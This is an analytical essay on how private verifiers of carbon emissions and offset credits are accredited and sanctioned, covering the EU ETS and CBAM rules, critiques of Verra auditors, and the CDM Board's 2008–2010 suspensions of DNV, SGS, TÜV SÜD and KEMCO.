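The European Commission has removed most of the verifier's work in one small area, airlines' reports on their climate effects other than carbon dioxide, including those of condensation trails. A report counts as verified if a tracking system run or approved by the Commission fills it in and the airline neither supplies nor changes any data. Larger airlines still need a verifier to check that the flights match those in their ordinary emissions report. This works because the data come from somewhere other than the airline, whereas data on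 a coal stockpile usually come from the company reporting the emissions.

Rules on verifiers also do not cover others with an interest in the market. According to Euronews' *Deloitte's dual role raises conflict-of-interest concerns in EU carbon market* (2026), the consultancy Deloitte buys EU-certified carbon removals while advising the European Commission on how businesses can use them, and a watchdog has questioned its role.

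### The Court of Auditors' criticism

Accreditation can keep verifiers honest only if public bodies do their part of the checking. In 2015 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported that they often had not. According to Carbon Pulse, a carbon-market news service, the Court found that national regulators had not adequately checked the verifiers and had made too few on-the-spot checks at plants. The Court also found that member states applied the rules on monitoring, reporting and verification unevenly. Some had not submitted all the required reports on how the EU ETS was working, and the Commission had not published its legally required annual report.

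The Court's findings mainly concerned the years from 2008 to 2012. The EU's common regulation on accrediting verifiers dates only from 2012, so the Court was mostly looking at an older and looser system, and it would be unfair to judge the present rules by its report. But the report does undermine the idea that verifiers in those years had much reason to fear for their accreditation, since a firm that expects nobody to check its work has little reason to give up a client to protect its accreditation.

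The Court recommended that member states put coherent controls in place, including inspections, and that the Commission make regulators improve their enforcement. The Commission accepted most of the recommendations addressed to it and promised to monitor member states more rigorously and examine their annual reports in detail. The member states responded that October in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 06/2015* (2015).

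The Commission replaced the 2012 regulation in 2018, saying experience had shown that it needed to be improved and clarified, and in 2020 added the breaks for lead auditors at plants. These changes made the rules for verifiers stricter. But the Court largely complained about how little the authorities checked, which is harder to fix by regulation. A regulator must now tell the accreditation body what it finds at plants, but it will find little if it inspects very few of them.

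### Verifiers of imported goods

The EU has since extended the model to factories abroad through the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), its levy on carbon-intensive imports. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets out how verifiers gain accreditation to check these factories' emissions from 1 January 2026 onwards.

The accreditation procedure for CBAM verifiers closely follows the one for the EU ETS. Assessors read the applicant's files, visit its office and watch its staff at work, and a certificate also lasts up to five years. A verifier already accredited for cement plants in the EU can apply to extend its accreditation to imported cement. Regulators use a common CBAM registry to share what they learn about verifiers.

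A verifier based in the EU normally has to apply for accreditation in its own country, because the European Commission does not want accreditation bodies to compete with each other. Bodies competing for applicants would face the same temptation as verifiers competing for clients. But a verifier based outside the EU may apply to any national body that offers CBAM accreditation. The Commission wanted more applicants and lower costs, which is understandable when factories all over the world need verifiers at once. The rule also lets a firm in Turkey or India ask several bodies how they work and pick the one it expects to be easiest.

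Peer evaluation is the main protection against this. A national body that fails its evaluation is not allowed to provide accreditation services, so a very lax one risks losing the work. But modest differences in strictness could survive, and those may be enough to attract applicants to the more lenient bodies.

Distance makes the other checks harder as well. A regulator in the EU can send its own inspectors to the cement plant if the verified figures look odd, but it can't inspect a steelworks in India in the same way, so it has to rely more on the verifier's opinion there. The accreditation body can still send assessors to watch an audit in India, at greater expense.

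## The case against relying on private verifiers

A verifier at an Indian steelworks works far from any EU regulator, but it can test the scales and compare the coal with the invoices, and a second verifier who doubts the result can repeat both checks. There is no similar check on what an investor would have done without carbon credits. Some critics therefore think that no verifier, however independent and well paid, can make a claim reliable if it depends on such a judgement. They think regulators should measure emissions or inspect plants themselves, and stop accepting claims that nobody can measure.

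### Measured and counterfactual claims

The wind farm that earns 80,000 credits a year depends on a meter reading, an estimate of how much the grid's other power stations emit, and a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without the credits. If the meter reads 2% too high, the farm receives about 1,600 credits too many. If the power it displaces emits 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour instead of the estimated 0.8, it receives 10,000 too many. If the investors would have built the farm anyway, none of the 80,000 credits represents a real reduction in emissions. A technician can test the meter, and an analyst can compare the grid estimate with fuel records, but the investors' intentions affect the result most and are the hardest to check.

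The cement plant's emissions report contains almost nothing of this kind, so someone could accept private verification of the plant's coal but reject it for the wind farm.

The distinction between the two kinds of claim isn't perfectly sharp, since a control group can sometimes show roughly what would have happened without the project. One CDM method for efficient light bulbs had developers track how far such bulbs spread among people outside the project. But the monitoring was so complex and costly that only one project used the method, according to *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study by the German Öko-Institut and its partners for the European Commission.

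### Who audited the discredited projects

In July 2025 the journal Science published *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, an editorial by Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. They set out their evidence in a longer report.

Giles and Coglianese looked at 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest registry for credits that companies buy voluntarily. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice or distributed cleaner cooking stoves, and Verra or peer-reviewed researchers had already found that they claimed far too many credits. Giles and Coglianese wanted to know whether a few bad auditors had approved them all. In replies to critics that REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*, they explain that 21 of the 33 auditors then approved by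 Verra, or 64%, had worked on at least one of the projects' 305 audits.

Verra, the registry, disagrees in *Beyond the Headlines*. It blames alleged fraud by one stove developer and outdated rules for forest projects, and points out that it suspended four auditors over rice projects. By its own count, four auditors did most of the faulty validations, and the 95 projects are less than 4% of its total.

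Both counts can be right, because one bad audit is enough to put a firm among the 21. An auditor that had worked on 50 randomly chosen Verra projects would have an 86% chance of having worked on at least one of the 95. The 64% figure therefore makes it unlikely that one or two firms did all the bad audits, but it doesn't show that the typical auditor is careless. Verra's figure would show that four firms were worse than the rest only if those four did a larger share of the faulty validations than of the sound ones.

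Giles has a better argument, which is that an audit involves many judgements. She told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that she counted more than 100 in a single audit. Suppose 20 of them each set a figure, and the number of credits is the product of those 20 figures. If the auditor accepts a figure that is 2% too high each time, the number of credits will be 49% too high, though none of the 20 decisions would look wrong to a reviewer.

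More review may not help either. In *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast episode from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, Giles described an experiment in which financial auditors had to explain their reasoning to a small board. Their bias towards the client grew, apparently because they became more committed to their position.

Most of this argument is about who pays the auditor, a problem that a different payer might solve. But Giles also thinks that auditors, whoever they are, cannot be the sole guarantors of credits. She and Coglianese do not propose a replacement. She said on the podcast that there was "no easy fix", that offsets needed a significant redesign, and that the industry would first have to admit the problem.

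Benedict Probst, who leads a climate research group at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, told Mongabay that many crediting methods would still be flawed even if the audits were fixed. He said the first step should be to exclude project types that clearly don't work. In 2024 he and his colleagues reviewed projects that had earned nearly a billion credits, and estimated that more than 84% of the credits did not represent real emissions cuts.

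The auditors' own trade association told Giles and Coglianese that auditors check whether a project follows the rules, and that whoever runs the scheme is responsible for the quality of the credits. If the rules are bad, an auditor can apply them perfectly and still approve a credit that represents no real emissions reduction.

Under the CDM's light bulb rules for small projects, programmes that handed out efficient bulbs automatically counted as additional. Yet such bulbs already had 29% of the Indian market in 2012–13, by one estimate that Cames and colleagues cite. A bulb cost about $2 and saved $2.87 to $9.77 of electricity a year, while credits at $3 to $5 each would have added at most 25 cents. A verifier who confirmed that an Indian programme met this flawed rule would have been correct, no matter who paid for the opinion.

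### Rating the CDM by project type

Cames and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the CDM had this problem. They examined 12 project types, which covered about three quarters of all projects, using the rules and registered projects as of 1 January 2014. For each type, they asked how much credit income changed its profitability, whether the technology was spreading without credits, and whether the rules overstated the emissions cuts. They also read the files of randomly chosen projects to see how developers and verifiers applied the main tests of additionality. They rated each type by how likely its cuts were to be additional and not overstated.

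| Likelihood of real cuts | Share of projects | Share of potential credits, 2013–2020 | Main project types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 73% | Wind, hydro, waste heat recovery, switching fossil fuels |
| Medium | 13% | 20% | Biomass power, landfill gas, coal mine methane |
| High | 2% | 7% | Destroying waste gases at nitric acid plants and, under newer rules, at refrigerant plants |

Cames and colleagues reached the 85% figure by rating types of project, not individual projects, so a wind farm that really needed the credits still counts as "low". Wind and hydro make up most of the "low" group. If both moved up to "medium", the group would shrink to 8% of projects and about 10% of credits. The reliability of the headline figures therefore depends largely on whether these two technologies were rated correctly.

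That judgement is quite well supported. Credits made up a small part of a typical wind or hydro project's income, so ordinary uncertainty about the rest of its income could be larger than the credits themselves. Suppose the wind farm sells its power at €60 per megawatt-hour and earns €6 million a year from it, plus €1.04 million from credits. A forecast that is 10% too low on output and 8% too low on price would understate the farm's income by about as much as the credits bring in. The farm would then appear to need credits when it didn't, and a verifier could not call either assumption absurd.

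Some developers seem to have used this freedom. Nearly all Chinese wind projects used a government figure of 8% as the lowest acceptable return. Most reported a return of 6% to 7% without credits and 8% or slightly more with them. About 70 projects with returns of 4% to 6% assumed credit prices as high as €17, compared with a median assumption of €10 across the CDM. This pattern is suspicious, especially because the rules did not require anyone to show that credits lifted the return above 8%, though Cames and colleagues do not regard it as proof of manipulation.

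Verifiers had become more thorough. In more than 80% of validation reports in the sample from 2014, the verifier confirmed having checked at least some of the key financial assumptions, and developers disclosed far more data than in 2007. Yet the share of doubtful projects had risen from Schneider's rough estimate of 40% in 2007. The estimates used somewhat different methods, but the main cause of the rise was a change in the kinds of project. In 2007 about two thirds of credits came from projects whose only income was credits, such as those that destroy waste gases, but later less than a quarter did. Better checking may have helped, but it clearly did not make up for admitting projects whose claims were so hard to check.

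Some counterfactuals are easy to judge. A factory earns nothing by destroying a waste gas, so without credits or a legal requirement, it probably wouldn't do so. Cames and colleagues therefore wanted to keep crediting the few project types that were highly likely to produce real cuts and, outside the poorest countries, to exclude most energy projects. They thought governments could simply regulate some waste gases, which removes the need to ask what the factory would have done.

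Schneider himself later co-wrote *Lessons Learned from the Kyoto Mechanisms for the Article 6.4 Mechanism* (Schneider, Jung and colleagues, 2024), which gave advice on the CDM's successor under the Paris Agreement. He and his colleagues concluded that the successor could adopt the CDM's rules on accrediting verifiers with only minor adjustments, but needed stronger rules on additionality and on calculating emission cuts. They also suggested lists of project types to exclude.

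### Replies from the industry

IETA (2017), a trade association for emissions trading, told the Öko-Institut that its study was a flawed "desk review" with little input from the developers of more than 7,000 projects. IETA argued that clean energy projects in developing countries often stall even when they look profitable on paper, and that credits had helped get them built. If so, a good return does not prove that a project would have gone ahead without credits. According to Carbon Mechanisms' *CDM critique helpful, overzealous and under fire itself*, the study was contentious enough that the German environment ministry had other experts review it.

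IETA also pointed out that many projects had stalled since the market declined, particularly in Africa, which suggests that they did need the credits. This is a good argument because it relies on what developers did rather than what they forecast. But it applies only to the projects that stalled, and IETA admitted that domestic incentives had kept some others running.

IETA's complaint that the study ignored third-party audits is weaker, because Cames and colleagues had read a sample of validation reports. IETA itself had long wanted to replace case-by-case tests of additionality with standard benchmarks and lists of approved project types. This change would leave verifiers with much less to judge, which is close to what the critics want.

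### Could public inspectors do better?

A public inspector would know no more than a private verifier about what the wind farm's investors would have done. Public inspection is a serious alternative only for claims that someone can measure, such as the cement plant's coal use, and even there it has problems.

One difficulty with having the regulator check emissions claims itself is staffing. Suppose a country has 400 plants and each takes eight days to check. If the work falls in the 60 or so working days before the 31 March deadline, the regulator needs more than 50 inspectors, who have little to do after the deadline. A private firm can move its people to other work. The regulator could instead use three inspectors to check 20 plants chosen at random and leave the rest to private verifiers, but plants would take the threat of inspection seriously only if the penalties were high.

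Inspectors can also be corrupt. The faulty weighbridge saved the cement plant up to €396,000, enough to pay for a large bribe. A regulator may also go easy on a plant without being bribed, because the government wants to protect a big employer. Private verifiers can be bribed too, but a plant can also replace a strict one, which it can't do with an inspector the regulator sends.

Some plants use secret processes, and their owners may not want government inspectors to see them. A law can bind these inspectors to secrecy as firmly as a contract binds a private auditor. Finding inspectors who understand the processes is harder, especially for a small country.

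Private checks are also good at catching honest mistakes. If a clerk enters 1,200 tonnes of coal as 12,000, the plant's owner will buy far too many allowances unless the verifier notices. The client wants accuracy in such cases, so the fee does no harm. A regulator that abolished private verification would lose this service or have to provide it itself.

### Three questions that divide the views

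The three views differ on whether verifiers fail because clients pay them or because they lack skill and time, whether the threat of suspension changes how they work, and whether their reports would be more accurate if someone else paid them.

Bias and incompetence should leave different patterns of error. Suppose plants make 100 mistakes that overstate their emissions and 100 that understate them. An unskilled but impartial verifier might catch 60 of each. One that favours its clients might catch 80 of the overstatements, which cost the plants money, but only 40 of the understatements. Plants may hide understatements more carefully, so even an impartial verifier could miss more of them. Researchers would therefore ideally insert the errors themselves. If verifiers still missed more understatements, that would support critics who blame the verifiers' dependence on client fees, while equal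 misses would support those who want better training and accreditation.

The most useful evidence on whether the threat of suspension improves verification would come from verifiers that kept their accreditation while a competitor lost it. The threat would be working if they then found more errors and independent measurements agreed more closely with the reports they approved. It would look weak if they only produced more documentation, or if suspended firms soon returned to the same clients. Critics of private verification would gain support if verifiers followed every procedure and still approved projects that would have gone ahead without the credits.

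To test whether the choice of payer affects accuracy, a regulator could randomly assign plants either to the usual arrangement or to a verifier that someone else chooses and pays, and then measure the same emissions again. More accurate reports in the second group would count against the client-pays model. If the groups did not differ, accurate reports in both would support the defenders of accreditation, while inaccurate ones would suggest that private verifiers are failing for some other reason. The same experiment on additionality would be much harder to interpret. Verifiers paid by someone else might reject more wind farms, but without a second measurement nobody could tell whether those farms would have been built without carbon credits.

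## What the Clean Development Mechanism suspensions showed

Between November 2008 and March 2010, the Executive Board of the CDM suspended its three largest verifiers, DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD. It also suspended most of the accreditation of a smaller one, the Korea Energy Management Corporation (KEMCO). The Board's published reasons for each suspension help show whether verifiers failed through bias or incompetence, and whether the threat of suspension made them more careful.

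### From spot-check to suspension

The CDM Executive Board's *Procedure for Accrediting Operational Entities by the Executive Board*, in the version that applied to SGS, set a three-year accreditation term. Assessors had to visit the verifier's office at least once in that time, whereas EU assessors must return every year. CDM assessors also checked individual jobs, reviewing the documents for validations and observing verifications at the project site.

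The Board could order a spot-check at any time. A doubtful project, a change of staff or ownership at the verifier, or a formal complaint could prompt one. Rival verifiers could file complaints, which was sensible because a strict verifier that loses work to a lax one has a reason to speak up, while the client does not.

Once the Board had set the scope of the spot-check, its accreditation panel of technical experts sent an assessment team at the verifier's expense. The team recorded any non-conformities, and the verifier had ten days to comment on the draft report. The panel then recommended that the Board confirm the accreditation, suspend some or all of it, or withdraw it. The verifier could argue its case at a hearing before the Board decided. A suspension took effect at once, although formally the Board was only recommending it to the parties to the Kyoto Protocol.

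The verifier then had to correct its faults within a set period, which was six months in all four cases. When it reported that it had finished, the assessment team checked the corrections and the Board decided whether to lift the suspension. If the verifier missed the deadline, the panel had to recommend withdrawal.

### DNV and SGS

DNV, a Norwegian certification firm, had validated close to half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM Accreditation Reinstated* (2009). In early November 2008 an assessment team visited DNV's Oslo office and found five non-conformities, listed in the CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV*.

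Several of the findings concerned whether DNV could show that the right people had done the work. DNV assigned staff by broad sector, without analysing what expertise each technical area within the sector required. The team sampled five projects and found no proof in some files that the named sector expert had contributed. In another sample, one validation had no evidence of a technical review, and the person who approved one verification was not qualified to do so. DNV had also neglected its internal audits and could not show that it had properly considered the Board's repeated questions about its projects.

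At the hearing, DNV questioned whether the rule on technical areas was clear. It said its procedures did not require staff to document contract reviews, and that it had sent evidence of technical review after the visit. The Board was not satisfied and suspended DNV on 28 November.

DNV's point about clarity had merit. The CDM Executive Board's *Forty-Fourth Meeting Report* (2008) shows that the Board adopted its manual on validating and verifying projects at the same meeting. *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010) notes that the Kyoto parties had asked for such a manual in December 2006.

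Another verifier, the Japan Consulting Institute, had a hearing at that meeting. It brought detailed evidence that it had already corrected its faults, and the Board sent a team to check instead of suspending it. In February the Board confirmed the institute's accreditation. The Board seems to have used suspension mainly to get faults fixed. That approach is reasonable for honest mistakes, but verifiers have less reason to avoid faults if they can escape a penalty by correcting them after assessors find them.

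The SGS case began when SGS United Kingdom asked the Board to allow a deviation from the rules for a single project. The information it gave did not match that in two earlier requests for credits and a request to revise the monitoring plan. The Board did not think the inconsistency had affected the number of credits issued, but it doubted the quality of the verification and ordered a spot-check.

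The CDM Executive Board's *Details of Non-conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* lists six faults. SGS's internal reviewers had missed the inconsistency, as well as gaps in draft reports. SGS had approved staff for technical areas mainly because they had taken part in earlier audits, although the rules required working experience. SGS told the hearing that it would finish its corrections by the end of October 2009. The assessment team had not yet checked any of them, and the Board suspended SGS on 11 September.

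SGS had not identified the technical areas within some sectors. This was close to the first fault on DNV's list, which the Board had published more than nine months earlier. If the threat of suspension worked as defenders of accreditation expect, SGS should have read the list and checked its own office for the same problem. The Board adopted a new accreditation standard in 2009, so the requirements were changing as SGS tried to meet them, but SGS had a strong reason to keep up because it had just seen its largest competitor lose its accreditation.

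### TÜV SÜD and KEMCO

Assessors were checking whether TÜV SÜD had carried out earlier corrections when they noticed that it had withdrawn some projects. They looked into these projects and concluded that the firm had given some of them a positive opinion despite having concerns about their additionality. The CDM Executive Board agreed that this cast doubt on the firm's ability to deliver "a sound opinion that was not influenced by undue pressure" (*TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension*). The Board also objected that TÜV SÜD let staff qualify for a technical area after three months' experience. It suspended the firm on 26 March 2010.

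Lack of skill can't explain the first finding, because TÜV SÜD had noticed the problem. Bazerman and his colleagues describe an unconscious bias in which auditors sincerely come to believe the convenient conclusion. The finding doesn't fit that explanation either, because someone at TÜV SÜD had doubts and the firm approved the projects anyway.

The Board did not say who had applied the pressure. A client is the obvious candidate, but a manager with a backlog to clear could have pushed just as hard. An auditor could also have concerns about a project and still judge, on balance, that it passes. In *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension*, Carbon Market Watch urged the Board to publish the validation reports in question, which would have helped outsiders tell these explanations apart.

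TÜV SÜD appealed. The appeal panel concluded that the questions raised in the appeal "were not substantiated", but it also carried out a review and made recommendations of its own. The Board said in a footnote to its decision that this went beyond the panel's mandate. The decision does not include the recommendations, so a reader cannot tell whether they would have helped TÜV SÜD. The Board had a great deal of control over appeals because it received them from verifiers and made the final decision.

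KEMCO, the Korean verifier, was applying for re-accreditation when its problems emerged. The CDM Executive Board's *Korea Energy Management Corporation Modalities of the Suspension* gives two reasons for rejecting the application. KEMCO had still not built the validation manual into its procedures, despite many opportunities, and it let staff qualify on the basis of energy auditing alone. Its existing accreditation ran until 2012, so the Board suspended that accreditation in 12 of 15 sectors and left it in place in the other three, which included energy production and chemicals. KEMCO also appealed, with the same result as TÜV SÜD.

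### Payment or incompetence?

The Board based the four suspensions on 15 findings: five at DNV, six at SGS and two each at TÜV SÜD and KEMCO. Only one mentions pressure. The rest concern staff qualifications, internal reviews and audits, procedures or records. Schneider and Mohr found problems with staff competence in all four cases. On a simple count, the evidence points strongly to incompetence.

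Assessors mostly work from files, where a missing qualification is easy to find but a phone call from an impatient client leaves no trace unless someone writes it down. Suppose they detect pressure at only one in ten of the firms that give in to it. The chance of at least one finding would then be 34% if all four firms had given in, and 10% if only one had. A single finding is therefore poor evidence that pressure was rare. The assessors caught TÜV SÜD because it had left signs of its doubts, which a more cynical firm would not have done.

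Missing technical reviews could result from poor management or from competition for clients. A review costs money and delays the report. A badly run firm may skip it because senior staff are overworked, while a firm competing for clients may skip it to give them the cheap, fast result they want. The review is also the step most likely to stop an auditor from being too generous, so a firm that wants to please its clients has little reason to protect it. It would help to know whether the skipped reviews were concentrated among large clients or doubtful projects, but outsiders cannot check because the Board published neither the spot-check reports nor the names of the projects that assessors sampled at DNV.

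Some details suggest incompetence rather than bias towards clients. An auditor who distorts figures for a client will normally do so in the client's favour, yet the Board did not think that SGS's inconsistent filings had affected the credits. KEMCO's faults look like those of a beginner, and it had little carbon business to protect. According to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*, it had validated only 0.8% of projects and verified the emission cuts of just one.

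The rejected projects give some support to the other side. Schneider and Mohr report that the Board cited a failure to prove additionality in about 80% of rejections, and that in about 60% it found the developer had not justified key figures in its financial analysis. The developers of some Chinese hydropower projects, for example, assumed that their plants would deliver 20–25% less electricity to the grid than they generated. Assumptions like this make a project look less profitable, and so more in need of credits. The verifiers accepted these figures. They might have done so without thinking because they were overworked, or because they didn't want to upset the client.

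### How much a suspension hurt

| Verifier | Suspended | Reinstated | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 28 November 2008 | 13 February 2009 | 11 weeks |
| SGS United Kingdom | 11 September 2009 | 4 December 2009 | 12 weeks |
| TÜV SÜD | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks |
| KEMCO (12 of 15 sectors) | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks |

A suspended verifier could continue working under its existing contracts. It could visit projects, write reports and answer the Board's questions about requests it had already submitted, but it could not publish new project documents for comment or submit new requests for registration or credits. A verifier that expected to return within a few months could therefore keep its staff busy and submit the finished work later.

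SWZ Maritime reports that only a limited number of DNV's projects suffered delays. TÜV SÜD was the second-largest validator, with nearly a fifth of all validated projects, and had verified 21% of the emission cuts. But Alessandro Vitelli, an analyst at IDEAcarbon, told Eco-Business that the UN's backlog was so large that other firms' credits would replace TÜV SÜD's.

In the incentive model above, a suspension cost a verifier €1,000,000. For a verifier with 100 clients, each bringing in €5,000 of profit a year, losing all profit for 11 weeks would cost only about €105,000, and 18 weeks would cost about €173,000. At €105,000, a lenient opinion that gains the verifier €10,000 is profitable on average unless the chance of detection exceeds about 9.5%. The real cost would also include the spot-check, the corrections and any clients who left for good. But unless many clients left, these suspensions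 were too short to deter a verifier mainly interested in money.

Clients could lose more than the verifier did. An 11-week wait for registration would cost the wind farm credits worth roughly €220,000. Holliday, in *DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*, warned of such delays when the Board suspended DNV. The risk gives developers a good reason to avoid a verifier that seems likely to lose its accreditation, which is how reputation is supposed to work. But developers need to know which verifiers are at risk, and the Board did not disclose most of that information.

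The Board knew that suspensions hurt developers who had done nothing wrong. In its *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009), the CDM Accreditation Panel called some harm to projects "inevitable" and recommended alternative sanctions. It also noted that the Board had recently accredited more verifiers, so suspending one or two would no longer leave developers with too few to choose from. However, having more verifiers also makes it easier for a developer to drop one that is too strict.

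The Board kept monitoring the firms it reinstated. It ended DNV's suspension on condition of another visit within three months and checks on five randomly chosen projects, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Forty-Fifth Meeting Report* (2009). It closed this follow-up in February 2010 but ordered a second spot-check of DNV in July, according to its *Fifty-Fifth Meeting Report* (2010). That November, it dropped DNV's sites in India and China from the spot-check, closed the spot-check and confirmed DNV's accreditation. The Board's *Fifty-Eighth Meeting Report* (2010) gives no reason for excluding the two countries. SGS did better than DNV. The Board closed its follow-up of SGS in May 2010, and SGS later passed a performance assessment.

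KEMCO's reinstatement was less reassuring because KEMCO had failed another performance assessment in May 2010, while it was still partly suspended. The Board lifted the suspension two months later, and its accreditation panel planned three more assessments.

Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, also complained that TÜV SÜD had published a project document for comment in April 2010, although the suspension barred it from doing so. The Board had already been reviewing that project because an earlier comment period was too short, so the upload may have come under the exception for documents the Board had requested.

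### The Öko-Institut's grades

Working for the environmental group WWF, the German Öko-Institut rated the largest verifiers in 2009 and 2010. Its first report, *A rating for DOEs* (2009), was meant to show the market how well each verifier met the Board's requirements. It cites the Board's spot-checks, which had revealed serious shortcomings.

The method grades each verifier from A to F based on what happened to the projects it approved. A project scores 1 if the Board registered it automatically, −1 if the Board rejected it, and something in between if it needed a review or corrections. The verifier's average score determines its grade. For example, a verifier would earn an E if 35% of its projects were registered automatically, 40% after corrections, and 15% after a full review and corrections, while 10% were rejected.

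The 2010 rating drew on 915 projects that requested registration between April 2008 and March 2010. Only five verifiers had handled at least 40 of them, the minimum for a grade. The 2009 grades come from Carbon Market Watch's *Non-compliance by DOEs should be sanctioned*.

| Verifier | 2009 grade | 2010 grade | Suspended by March 2010? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Nord | D | D | No |
| TÜV SÜD | D | E+ | Yes |
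| SGS | E | E+ | Yes |
| DNV | F | E+ | Yes |
| Bureau Veritas | F | F | No |

DNV's underlying score from the Öko-Institut fell after its suspension, and its grade improved only because the grading rules changed. In 2009 the Öko-Institut gave DNV an automatic F because the Board had suspended it, but it dropped that rule in 2010. Across all verifiers, the share of projects that the Board registered automatically fell from 41% to 36%, while the share it rejected rose from 6% to 7%.

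These figures give no sign that the suspensions made verifiers more careful, but they are a weak test. The 2010 rating covers DNV's work from both before and after its suspension, and the Board may have become stricter over that period. River Resource Hub's *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated* emphasizes that the Board rejected five projects at the meeting where it reinstated DNV, and that DNV had audited all five. But DNV could not submit new requests while it was suspended, so those projects show how it worked before the suspension.

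The ratings are even less suited to measuring bias. The Board reviewed only projects that verifiers had approved, so every error it found was a wrongful approval. An impartial but careless verifier would also have made such errors, and its wrongful refusals would not have been counted. A verifier that helped a developer deceive the Board would have received the highest rating.

Some rejections also had little to do with the verifier. The Board turned down 14 Chinese wind farms because their developers could not rule out that lower electricity tariffs had reduced the incentive to invest in wind power. Verifiers complained that the Board issued new guidance at nearly every meeting, sometimes after they had submitted a project.

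TÜV SÜD shared the best grade in 2009, less than a year before the Board suspended it over undue pressure. Bureau Veritas received the worst grade in both rounds of grading and kept its accreditation. A verifier could evidently be good at getting the Board to accept projects and still approve some that it had doubts about.

The Board was developing a similar scoring system to decide when to order spot-checks. Schneider and Mohr calculated that, under the system's first thresholds, a verifier could wrongly confirm additionality in 60% of its projects before triggering a spot-check. They wanted much lower thresholds, published scores and automatic penalties, including fines.

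By 2012 the Board's monitoring showed improvement. Betzenbichler (2012), who chaired the verifiers' forum, wrote in its response, *Call for public input on "Issues included in the annotated agenda"*, that the Board attributed this mainly to clearer guidance, joint training and more contact with verifiers. This fits the view that many earlier failures came from inexperience and vague rules. Betzenbichler also asked the Board to keep each verifier's scores confidential, arguing that they varied largely by chance and that clients would misread them. His worry about small samples was fair, but secrecy also protected verifiers that really were worse than the rest.

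### Who should replace false credits

None of the four suspension decisions ordered a verifier to replace credits. The CDM's founding rules could require this after a suspension, but the Board had no agreed procedure for it and spent several years arguing with the verifiers over what the procedure should be.

Bloomberg's *UN CO2 Auditors Seek Time Limit* (October 2010) reported that the Board wanted the authority to make verifiers buy and cancel credits to replace those issued improperly. The verifiers' forum replied that the liability could be "orders of magnitude greater than the financial returns" and that they might have to leave the CDM. Their estimate was realistic. If a verifier charges €15,000 to validate the wind farm and the credits turn out to be worthless, replacing one year's credits costs 69 times the fee, and replacing five years' credits costs almost 350 times the fee.

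*UN Emissions Board Seeks to Fix 'Deficiencies' in Auditor Plan* (Carr, 2010) reported that the Board wanted the December 2010 climate talks to revise several proposals in the plan, including one to suspend firms during an investigation. Another proposal would have let rival verifiers conduct the review, creating a new conflict of interest because a rival could win clients by finding fault.

The two sides were still far apart in September 2012. The UN climate secretariat's latest draft limited how far back a claim could go and let verifiers appeal. Betzenbichler objected that the appeal was not independent, that total liability had no cap, and that the definition of professional care was too vague. He doubted any insurer would cover such a risk.

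The forum attached its own draft, under which a verifier would be liable only for fraud or professional negligence within the past five years. A verifier that reported its own mistake and cancelled an equal number of credits would face no further action. This is a sensible incentive to report mistakes, because the verifier is often the first to know about them. It is also fair not to make a verifier pay when a client has deceived it with forgeries that a careful auditor could not have detected.

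The draft also exempted any "difference of technical opinion" with the Board, as long as the verifier's opinion was competent. This exemption could have covered most disputes about additionality. A verifier that accepted a doubtful electricity forecast could have called its judgment a competent opinion, and the Board would have had to prove otherwise. Like file reviews, the rule would have caught verifiers that skipped the work but few that were too generous.

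Betzenbichler asked the Board not to submit the secretariat's draft to the Kyoto parties. The forum's draft stated that the founding rules on liability had never been implemented word for word. Nearly four years after the Board suspended DNV, verifiers still had little reason to expect that they would have to pay for false credits.

### The developer still hires the verifier

In September 2009, shortly after SGS lost its accreditation, the accreditation panel considered having the Board hire the verifiers, a reform that critics such as Lund favour. The panel accepted that this would remove any temptation to please the developer, but it listed six difficulties and advised the Board to keep the existing system.

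Most of these difficulties look manageable. The panel worried that verifiers couldn't plan their staffing and that the Board might hire a firm that lacked the staff for the job, but the Board could have asked verifiers to bid for work they had the capacity to do. Verifiers could also have declared any ties to a project before accepting the job, which the panel feared the Board might not know about. The panel also raised possible disputes over who got which project, a heavy administrative burden and the question of how to pay verifiers. Legal liability was a harder problem, because a developer might have had a claim against the Board if the Board had chosen an incompetent verifier and then rejected the project.

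The CDM Executive Board followed the panel's advice the next month, according to its *Fiftieth Meeting Report* (2009). It decided to tighten the accreditation standard to bar verifiers from checking projects for any client that had bought other services from them or a related company. The ban did not cover other third-party certification, so a strict verifier could still lose a developer's more valuable business in quality and safety certificates.

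Five months later the Board suspended TÜV SÜD. It told the firm to find the root cause of its problems and make sure its work was independent, but left developers in charge of hiring verifiers.

The CDM's accreditation system still operates on a small scale. The Board re-accredited six verifiers in the latest reporting year, and two gave up their accreditation altogether, according to UNFCCC (2025).

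Under the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, which succeeds the CDM, a UN body, now called the Supervisory Body, still accredits the verifiers, and project developers still choose and pay them. This broadly matches the 2024 advice of Schneider, Jung and colleagues. The stricter additionality rules they also wanted should leave verifiers with fewer doubtful cases. In those that remain, verifiers will have to decide, as TÜV SÜD did, whether to refuse a client that is paying for the opinion.

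## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

The CDM's Executive Board never hired the verifiers itself, so its records can't show whether doing so would have made their opinions more accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this idea more directly in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors, while the researchers assigned and paid auditors for the rest. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' accuracy.

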